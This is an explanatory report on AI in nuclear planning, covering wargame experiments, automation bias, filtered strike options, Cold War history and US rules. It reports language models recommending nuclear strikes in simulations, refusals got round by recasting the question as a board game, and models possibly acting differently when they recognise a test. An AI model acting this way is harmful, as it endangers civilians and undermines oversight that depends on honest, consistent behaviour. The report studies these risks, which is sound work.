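In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found a much larger effect from changing the language. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest for resources. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear attack would win immediately, and that the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

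The table shows how often four of the models launched a nuclear attack, with English first and Japanese second:

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

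When Alpha was already winning and did not need to attack, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 percent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese runs. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

A second test used Claude Sonnet and the situation in which Alpha was winning. Touchent kept the instructions in English but added one to write all analysis in a particular language. The launch rate was 93 percent with English analysis and 37 percent with Japanese. Because the instructions were in English both times, a faulty translation is an unlikely explanation. But adding the instruction to analyze in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, although it contained nothing about being more aggressive.

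Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with the suffering of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Claude Sonnet did use moral language more often in Japanese. In the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The explanation is uncertain because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning, so the effect cannot depend only on Japan's history.

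### One model, three very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 64% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five recommendations | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
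| Touchent | Make one final move against a defenseless enemy | Launched in 100% of English runs |

Some of the difference comes from how researchers count. When they count games in which a nuclear weapon was used at least once, the rate can be high even if players rarely choose nuclear use on any given turn, because a long game offers many chances. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independent of the other turns, would use them at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games. With a 5 percent chance per turn, the figure would be 56 percent.

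The scoring rules also affect the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conventional attack has a 40 percent chance of winning and a nuclear attack has a 70 percent chance. If a win is worth 100 points and nothing else counts, the nuclear attack scores 70 points on average and the conventional one 40. If the rules also subtract 50 points for the people a nuclear attack kills, its average drops to 20. The experiments contain similar incentives. Touchent made launching the best move under the rules to see which models would hold back anyway. Launch rates from such a test measure how willing a model is to follow ruthless instructions, and cannot show how often it would favor a nuclear attack if the rules penalized one.

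In Payne's games, the player who chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves. After five turns of one game, a copy of Claude was 3.95 points behind another copy and close to defeat. Two turns later it threatened its opponent's cities, while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and it won the game. The rules reduced both sides' forces after nuclear attacks but did not subtract points for dead civilians. They also gave a losing player little reason to make concessions. The rules may therefore partly explain why the models did not concede.

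The options a model is given can also encourage escalation. Ten of Payne's 30 options involved nuclear threats or weapons. Jensen and colleagues checked their shorter list by repeating some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects, they proposed 40 alternatives, and only one included anything nuclear. Most combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The original list had therefore left out some conditional advice the models would have given, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

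A model may also act differently because it is in a game. Touchent used a board-game setting because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues instead told their models that the actions would have real consequences, though naming the nations after colors may have revealed that the scenario was simulated. A model that treats a crisis as a game might be more reckless than it would be with real lives at stake, or more careful if it recognizes the game as a safety test. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two effects.

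### What would experts have done?

GLM recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 23 percent of its crisis answers, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether that was unusually aggressive. Experts might have done so more often, particularly when advising a weak state that faced defeat. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, and neither Payne nor Touchent had people play the same games. Payne compares his models' behavior with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, but real leaders had more choices than his players, more time and much more to lose. The Taiwan game had human players but no nuclear weapons.

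The age of the models is another limit. The first experiment used models from 2023, and developers have released newer systems since the 2026 experiments. Newer models have not always behaved more like people. For example, GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. Because the studies also used different designs, comparing their results can't establish a trend. To find one, researchers would need to give each new model the same scenarios, along with new ones in case the old ones had entered its training data.

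### Would a model advise escalation in a real planning cell?

The experiments are strong evidence that many language models escalate in simulated crises, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in a planning cell, the small group of staff officers who prepare options for a commander. An officer there would probably ask a model to compare options or find weaknesses in a plan, rather than let it make the next move. The software might also have access to classified documents and a military's own instructions. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system could behave differently from the models they tested, and recommend testing each system separately.

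Those differences could make the advice better or worse. The instruction to consider de-escalation more than halved Mistral's score, and a military could add a similar instruction. It could also tell the model to help its side win, as Touchent did. Refusals would offer little protection, because rewording a question as a game was enough to get an answer. In the multiple-choice questions, refusals were rare even without rewording.

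The experiments give planners good reason to distrust any single answer from a language model. Small changes in wording, language or the order of work sometimes changed the recommendation, as did repeating the same question. This is a problem whenever an officer needs to know why one option ranks above another.

### Would people follow the advice?

Rivera and colleagues worried that officials might come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought, in effect letting it make the decisions. Neither their simulation, which included no officials, nor the later experiments could test this. In the Taiwan game, the experts played separately from the models and never saw the models' recommendations. Jensen and colleagues leave how people and models work together to future research.

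A suitable experiment would give two groups of officers the same crisis and let only one group consult a model. Researchers could see whether the advice changed the officers' decisions and whether the officers noticed when it was bad. They would also need to record how many times each officer asked. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, an officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer might ignore the model because its answers change, while one who already favored a threat might stop asking as soon as it recommends one.

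## How can computer-made options mislead decision-makers?

A leader who receives three strike options in a crisis can question each of them, but may not know how many others the software evaluated or why it dropped them. The data behind the options may be wrong, or the software may have searched for something the leader does not want. People can make these problems worse by trusting the results too readily or leaving no time to check them. Some of these failures have occurred in nuclear planning. Evidence for others comes from air defense, missile warning and experiments, and a few are still predictions.

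| What goes wrong | How it can lead to a bad decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or old data | The software recommends an attack on a target that has moved | Documented in warning and air defense, inferred for strike options |
| An aim that leaves out something leaders care about | Two options score the same although one kills far more people | Documented in American nuclear planning |
| A short menu | The best option never reaches the leader | Documented for menus that people wrote, inferred for software |
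| Too much trust in the machine | Somebody accepts wrong advice without checking it | Documented in air defense and in experiments |
| Too little time | Nobody questions a doubtful result | Mostly inferred |
| One error in several tools | Agreement between the tools looks like confirmation | Documented in nuclear war models, though its effect on leaders is inferred |
| Tampering | An enemy changes what the leader sees | Inferred |
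| An opponent who reacts to the speed | Each side acts sooner because it expects the other to | Inferred |

### An option that never reaches the screen

In a hypothetical case, a hostile country keeps its nuclear missiles in tunnels under a mountain. A president wants to keep them there for three days while diplomats arrange a ceasefire. Planning software generates several hundred options. Following a rule that planners set in peacetime, it discards any with less than a 0.8 chance of destroying the missiles, then displays the best three attacks that remain. One of the discarded options would block the tunnel exits with conventional bombs.

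| Option | Chance of destroying the missiles | Chance of stopping launches for three days | Estimated deaths | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear attack | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90,000 | Yes |
| Medium nuclear attack | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40,000 | Yes |
| Small nuclear attack | 0.84 | 0.84 | 15,000 | Yes |
| Conventional attack on the tunnel exits | 0.30 | 0.90 | 200 | No |

The president questions the advisers, rejects the two larger attacks and approves the smallest. The software had dropped a conventional attack from the options because it would probably have left the missiles intact. That attack would have been more likely to stop the launches and would have killed 200 people instead of 15,000.

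The filter in this case measures the wrong thing, destruction, when the president wants delay. The arithmetic is still correct, and the process satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule because a person makes the final decision. American targeting formulas used in real planning had a similar gap, since they left out civilian deaths.

Leaders such as Nixon also received poor lists of options from human planners, but his adviser Kissinger could go to Omaha and question those planners. If software removes an option, the reason may be a setting someone chose months earlier that nobody in the room remembers.

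In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, an article critical of nuclear automation, Klare (2020) warns that machines will do much of the work of narrowing a president's possible responses. Klare quotes a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, foresaw algorithms offering commanders "a menu of viable courses of action". Somebody has to define "viable" before the software can apply it, and in the tunnel example that definition decides the outcome.

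A president cannot study hundreds of options, so instead of offering a much longer menu, the software could show the best option that each rule removed, along with the reason. In the example, this would add one line to the screen and reveal the conventional attack. Advisers would still need to suggest possibilities that the software never generated, such as offering the other side a concession.

### Old data, shared data and false data

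A program can show a high chance of success against a target that is no longer there. Suppose a weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying a mobile launcher at its last known position, but the report of that position is six hours old and there is only an even chance that the launcher has stayed put. The real chance of destroying it is 0.45. If the software does not account for the age of the report, it will still show 0.9 and may rank this attack above a better one.

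Klare points out that developers have no data from a nuclear war, so they would have to train decision software partly on wargames, even though wargames are poor at predicting what leaders will do. Klare also doubts that software can judge intent. Troops moving toward a border may be preparing to attack or replacing another unit, and a human analyst can use knowledge of the political situation to tell the difference. Developers could give software some of that knowledge, but they would have few nuclear crises on which to test its judgment.

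Using several tools helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose a warning system, a plan generator and a wargame each give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. All three will be wrong together in 0.1 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10 percent if all the errors come from a shared database. A leader who hears that three systems agree may not know whether their errors are independent. QUICK's users faced a version of this problem, because the programs that evaluated its plans ignored failures that weapons share.

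Connections between military networks could spread errors. In 2020 General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that nuclear command and control and a planned network for conventional forces were "intertwined", although some nuclear elements would have to stay separate. Klare infers that data from a conventional battle could flow automatically into assessments of the nuclear threat. Sharing information could also correct mistakes, provided the system records where each report came from. Without that record, two copies of one report may look like two independent reports.

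An enemy could mislead decision-makers by tampering with the data, without seizing control of a weapon. In the tunnel example, lowering the small attack's estimated chance of success from 0.84 to 0.79 would take it off the screen and leave only the two larger nuclear attacks, and the display would still look normal. Klare argues that nuclear command systems will always be vulnerable to skilled hackers, however much governments spend on protecting them. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a nuclear strike option in this way, so this danger is an inference from the weaknesses of computer systems in general.

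### Do people trust the advice too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defense missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an error in an automated decision aid helped start a chain of human and machine failures, and the crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings made those failures worse.

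Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

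The people least familiar with AI had a 19 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance rose to 29 percent among people with middling familiarity and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Some familiarity may therefore make people more willing to rely on AI than either none or a lot. Much of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often right, and these percentages include those justified changes as well as mistaken ones.

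A later experiment came closer to measuring how often people switch to an AI's wrong answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of switching to its answer, and the civilians 18 percent. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians, which include rounds in which the AI was right.

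Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of these rounds, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that people distrust AI more than they over-trust it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians played five easy rounds each, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, so there should be roughly 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind. They report 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. People who sensibly kept a correct answer in those rounds would count as rejecting the advice.

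The difference between cadets and civilians in accepting wrong advice is more reliable, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI, had more military training, and answered the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. They also scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52 percent, but practice scores did not explain the difference in the statistical analysis. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

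These results may not apply to nuclear planning, because a cadet could check the AI's answer by looking at an aircraft's wings and tail, while an officer has no similar way to check whether an enemy will treat a strike as limited. The experiment's hardest rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, were closer to the officer's situation, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because participants could not verify the advice.

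The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. Another kind is failing to act because a machine gave no prompt, as when the president in the tunnel example does not ask for a conventional option. Training officers to question what a computer shows them might not teach them to look for omissions.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests resemble the task. A nuclear planning tool could pass thousands of tests of its code and weapons data, but no test could show that it would correctly predict how a nuclear war would unfold. Calling the tool "extensively tested" could therefore lead officers to trust its untested judgments more.

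More accurate software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and its wary users catch eight errors in ten. A better tool is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, but its users trust it and catch one error in ten. Users accept bad advice in 2 percent of cases with the first tool and 1.8 percent with the second, so their decisions barely improve even though the better tool makes a fifth as many errors.

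### When doubt helps and when it harms

False warnings of attack show why people must be able to doubt a computer. In the Colorado false alarms of 1980, staff could tell that the signals did not look like a plausible attack. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received an electronic warning of American missiles. He waited before informing his superiors, then told them he believed, correctly, that it was a computer error.

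This kind of doubt is reasonable because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system operates for 10,000 weeks and an enemy prepares an attack in only one of them. The system never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other weeks. It will produce about 101 alarms, only one of them real. A leader who thought of the system as "99 percent accurate" might conclude that an alarm was almost certainly genuine, when the chance would be about 1 percent.

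Klare cites Petrov's case to argue that machines are not capable of such doubts. This goes too far, because programmers can make a system wait for confirmation from a second sensor or report how uncertain it is. But they have to anticipate when it should wait, whereas Petrov could use his own sense that something was wrong.

Doubting a computer when it is right can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that people should always overrule the machine would have helped Petrov, but it would not have made the Vincennes disaster less likely. Crews need some way to compare the machine's answer with other evidence.

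These cases of warning and identification show that people with little time can mistake a faulty output for a fact or reject a correct one. They do not show how often a plan generator will fail. Planning is safer in that staff can review many options before a crisis. But its errors are harder to discover, because a false warning becomes obvious when no missiles arrive, while nobody finds out how a rejected strike option would have turned out.

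### The KGB's computer model

A computer program may have contributed to Soviet leaders' fear of an American attack in the early 1980s. According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer, 1997), in early 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a program developed several years earlier to assess world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. On 25 March, the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, introduced Operation RYAN to his officers, according to an archival record described by the National Security Archive (2018). The operation, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, required Soviet intelligence services to look for signs that the United States was preparing one.

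The model, sometimes called VRYAN, compared the two superpowers with a single score. Its designers set American economic, military and political power at 100 and believed the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or above. The model projected that Soviet power would fall to 45 by 1984, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Its database had more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a declassified American report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

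A score like this depends on the weights as well as the facts. In an invented example with only two elements, suppose the Soviet Union scores 70 for military power and 40 for economic power. If both count equally, the total is 55, below the safety line of 60. If military power counts for 70 percent, the total is 61, and the country appears safe. Leaders could not realistically have checked 40,000 such choices. Yet an article summarized by the National Security Archive called the results of a computerized Soviet method for comparing world forces "highly objective".

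Accounts differ on how the model affected Soviet decisions. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review declassified in 2015, the model was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that attacking first might be justified. The board believed that key Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. In November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

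*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) used archives from former Soviet allies to dispute this. Miles found that RYAN was still a research project in 1983, and its developers had not agreed on which warning signs to include. The candidates included unusually full government parking lots, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list of 292 signs was not ready until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". East Germany's foreign intelligence chief called the project a "burdensome waste of time". Miles found no sign that Soviet leaders had considered striking first because of the exercise.

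The two accounts may partly describe different systems. The older program that compared the superpowers could have been working in 1981, even though the system for detecting an imminent attack was still unfinished in 1983. A falling score from the older program could have worried leaders without giving them reason to expect an attack in a particular week.

Even this weaker claim is uncertain. Fischer thinks the origins of the 1981 alert are unclear and suggests it may have been a response to American naval and air operations near Soviet territory. *The National Interest* also acknowledges that nobody knows how much Soviet leaders believed the program. Miles has better evidence than the board about the state of the warning system, because he used records from countries that helped develop it, while the board interviewed American and British officials. But the KGB's archives have never been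 generally open to researchers, so neither account can establish what the Politburo thought of the score.

RYAN assessed the danger of war and did not choose targets or write strike options. But planning shares one of its problems, because a single number that combines many hidden judgments is hard to question. QUICK's scores also rested on such judgments, although its users could change the values and run the program again. A bad assessment could also lead to bad options even if the planning software made no errors. Leaders who wrongly believe an attack is coming may ask for options to strike first, and a good plan generator will produce them efficiently.

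### Does faster software give leaders more time?

Advocates of automation argue that leaders need help because they will have too much information and too little time. According to Klare, the existing American system could give decision-makers up to 30 minutes to assess a long-range missile attack and consider a response, while some newer missiles may take only five minutes to reach their targets. Advocates hope that AI could pick out the important reports, separate false alarms from real ones, and prepare a list of possible responses.

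In an invented example, a president has ten minutes to respond, and staff need six of them to prepare options, leaving four for the decision. Software that prepares the options in one minute would leave nine. But the president gains those five minutes only if officials do not use them for something else. If they wait five minutes longer for more data, the president again has four minutes to decide, though perhaps with better information.

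Faster work may also involve fewer people who could notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using AI-enabled software, matched the targeting performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This is strong evidence of greater efficiency, but it does not show whether the smaller team caught as many errors.

An opponent may also react to the speed. A country that expects its enemy to find and attack its missiles within minutes may put them on higher alert, give local commanders more authority or plan to launch sooner. Klare describes a possible "flash war", in which each side's computers wrongly classify the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and trigger precautions of their own. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

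Whether such a spiral develops depends on how strongly each side responds to the other, while speed determines how long leaders have to stop it. In another invented example, one side raises its alert level by 10 points, and each reply is a rise 1.2 times as large as the one before. The tenth reply is then a rise of about 62 points. If each reply is only 0.8 times as large as the one before, the tenth is about 1 point and the crisis fades. Leaders have ten days to notice the pattern and stop it if each reply takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute.

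No nuclear crisis has followed this path, so the flash war is a prediction. Such a war would require computers that can order military preparations, or people who approve every recommendation almost automatically. Software that only prepared options for a leader would be less likely to start such a spiral, unless both sides' leaders felt they had to choose immediately.

### What supporters and critics disagree about

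Some supporters want AI to do much more than generate options. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea in September 2019. He described himself as one of the strongest supporters of military AI but said that nuclear command and control made him pause.

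The case for the more modest uses is stronger than Klare allows. People without computers also overlook options, misread evidence and become attached to one explanation. The intelligence board criticized American analysts for such errors in the 1983 war scare. In 1984 the analysts told President Reagan, in two formal estimates, that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the estimates were more certain than the evidence justified and understated the risk. Miles's research suggests that the analysts may have been closer to the truth than the board believed, but they still gave the president one confident interpretation of very incomplete evidence.

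The board recommended presenting several interpretations, each with its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. For example, analysts might think there is a 90 percent chance that an opponent's warnings are propaganda and a 10 percent chance that they reflect real fear. If ignoring real fear would do 1,000 points of harm and taking precautions against propaganda would do 20, the expected harm is 100 points from ignoring the warnings and 18 from taking precautions. Precautions are therefore the better choice, even though the warnings are probably propaganda.

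Software could make this kind of comparison routine. It could show how each option performs if the main assumption is wrong, and list what an adviser has forgotten. It could also hide the less likely interpretation and display only one recommended response. Computers can widen a leader's view, as supporters say, or narrow it, as critics say, depending on what designers put on the screen and whether officials have time to use it.

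In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack. They also see modest progress in China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

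According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in the conflict with Iran. Its slower adoption of AI in nuclear systems reduces the immediate danger from computer-generated nuclear options. But in a war that began with conventional weapons, a president could still rely on an AI system's account of the enemy's actions when choosing among nuclear options written by people.

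## What do governments use now, and what limits have they set?

The American military now uses a lot of AI to plan conventional strikes. It keeps secret how far it uses newer AI to plan nuclear strikes, although officers have described actual and possible uses in logistics, warning and communications that affect the nuclear forces. Most of the limits governments have announced cover the decision to launch a weapon and leave planners free to use AI to prepare the options, but some bills before Congress in 2026 would restrict that use.

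### AI in conventional war plans

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that American military headquarters around the world have adopted decision support software such as the Maven Smart System, which speeds up targeting. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of U.S. Central Command wrote that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". He added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

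In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, says planners used to ask the software for a way to destroy something they had already picked. In the Iran war, he says, they also asked it what to attack and which weapons to use. This is close to what a nuclear plan generator does, so officers who get used to the method in conventional war may want it for nuclear planning too.

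The main obstacle is getting the data. CSET studied ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions, and found that individual units kept much of the necessary information in slides and homemade spreadsheets. STRATCOM may have less trouble getting data on its own targets, since it merged 24 databases into one in the 1990s. It would still need other commands' data to compare a nuclear option with a conventional one.

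Faster targeting also spreads data errors faster. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) warns against relying on AI assessments when nobody has adequately verified the intelligence behind them. Agahi cites an attack on 28 February 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Human approval offers little protection if the approver sees only the same faulty intelligence.

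### What Strategic Command has said

In June 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, discussed AI in a joint interview with General Randall Reed of U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment. The words "faster and sooner" in DefenseScoop's headline, *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, came from Reed, who was talking about transport, not nuclear war plans. His staff use AI to choose routes, forecast weather and sea conditions, and prepare options for Correll. Reed said this helps Correll "accelerate the development of options for his scheme of maneuver".

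Correll said that for nuclear weapons, STRATCOM would be "very deliberate about the technology we will employ" and would "maintain a human-in-the-loop for decision-making". Neither commander said in the interview that AI had chosen a nuclear target or ranked a nuclear option.

Logistics can still affect a strike plan. Correll named global strike, or long-range attack, as the obvious case in which STRATCOM depends on Reed's command. If an AI transport tool wrongly calculated that refueling aircraft could not reach a base in time, and planners dropped a bomber option as a result, the president would see a shorter list of options, even if nobody had used AI in the nuclear planning itself.

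Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, took a similar position in 2024, saying that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Air Force and Space Force officers set a looser standard at a 2025 symposium. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that they wanted people "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system, which carries on unless they stop it.

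Warning systems are another likely use. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.

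In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council staff, described possible uses of AI in nuclear planning. AI could recommend options by working out which targets other attacks had already destroyed, or which ones mattered less to the president's political aim. It could also reduce the number of nuclear weapons needed. Planners who are unsure where a mobile launcher is may need two or three nuclear weapons to destroy it, but a conventional weapon already circling nearby might destroy it instead if it received the location quickly enough. Vaddi acknowledged that many nuclear policy specialists, himself included, know little about what AI can do.

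### Finding missiles before they launch

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the stronger claim that the kind of AI used against Iran is "now coming to the nuclear arsenal". Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or preemptive strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off.

Much of the article's evidence concerns Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". The contract description that the magazine quotes does not mention nuclear weapons. The magazine also cites a 2024 report that Rhombus tracked North Korean missile launches for a government client, which the report did not name. This makes it plausible that a government would use such software to look for launchers, but it does not show that anyone uses it to choose nuclear targets.

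The magazine also reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions Rhombus's software made in 2023 were accurate, or 78 percent. This figure means little unless we know what the software was predicting. If a country launches a missile on 10 days out of 1,000, a program that predicts "no launch" every day will be right 99 percent of the time and miss every launch. A planner would need to know how often the software misses a launcher and how often it reports one that isn't there.

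The article is more convincing about the danger if the software works. Software that reliably found launchers would give planners new options for striking first, including conventional ones that a president might find easier to order. The magazine quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had opposed automating nuclear command, who calls widespread AI tracking of other countries' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Rhombus officials, however, say their software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

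### Rules about launching

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised that a person would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to Vaddi, no other officially recognized nuclear power had made such a promise, and Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he suggested a promise like this in 2021. Pentagon officials found the idea "weird" because they could not see why anyone would let AI make the decision. The promise was easy to give, since it ruled out something the military did not want to do. A limit on planning would be harder to agree on, because planners want faster software. McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether.

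The word "informing" means the 2022 promise covers more than the launch itself. Software that ranks options helps inform the president's decision, so a person should take part in that work too. But the promise does not specify how much the person must do. An officer who forwarded the software's top three options without looking at the rest could arguably satisfy it. The promise is also a policy, so a later president can change it without asking Congress.

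Congress adopted narrower wording in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defense policy law. President Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to Arms Control Today's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The relevant section, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. Although the section is law, it only states policy and contains no penalty or required test.

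The same section includes a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that AI could "improve the efficiency of planning processes to reduce the risk of collateral damage". The act also adds to planners' work by requiring an assessment of the forces needed to threaten every target in the president's guidance, including the expected growth in the number of targets over ten years.

In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made a joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons. A speaker at the *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarized it as affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls this an agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. That is broader than the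 quoted wording, which mentions only the decision. Vaddi, whose government spent about two years seeking the statement, would not call it an agreement. He thought it was valuable because both countries published the same sentence. Checking whether either country keeps its word would be hard, because both hide how they use AI in their militaries.

### Bills that would reach planning

Several members of Congress tried to turn these promises into binding law. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (AGORA, 2023) would have banned federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that lacked meaningful human control. It used the Pentagon's definition of such a system, a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. Planning software is not a weapon, so the bill would not have covered it. In March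 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would also apply only to launching or detonating a nuclear weapon.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further on 2 June 2026 with another Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which explicitly mentions choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes this as a proposed ban, but section 3 would put AI used for this purpose in a "high-consequence" category. An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or a more senior official would have to certify in writing that the Pentagon had tested the software, documented its assumptions and known weaknesses, and arranged to keep records of its use. The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a category of such software,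 or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. A nuclear crisis would probably qualify, so Congress might hear about a new planning tool only after a president had used its options.

The Senate Armed Services Committee did not adopt the targeting provision. On 10 June it approved a draft defense act for 2027, based largely on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Liang, the draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would require human supervision of military AI and records of how systems select targets. But Coons and Reed's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable.

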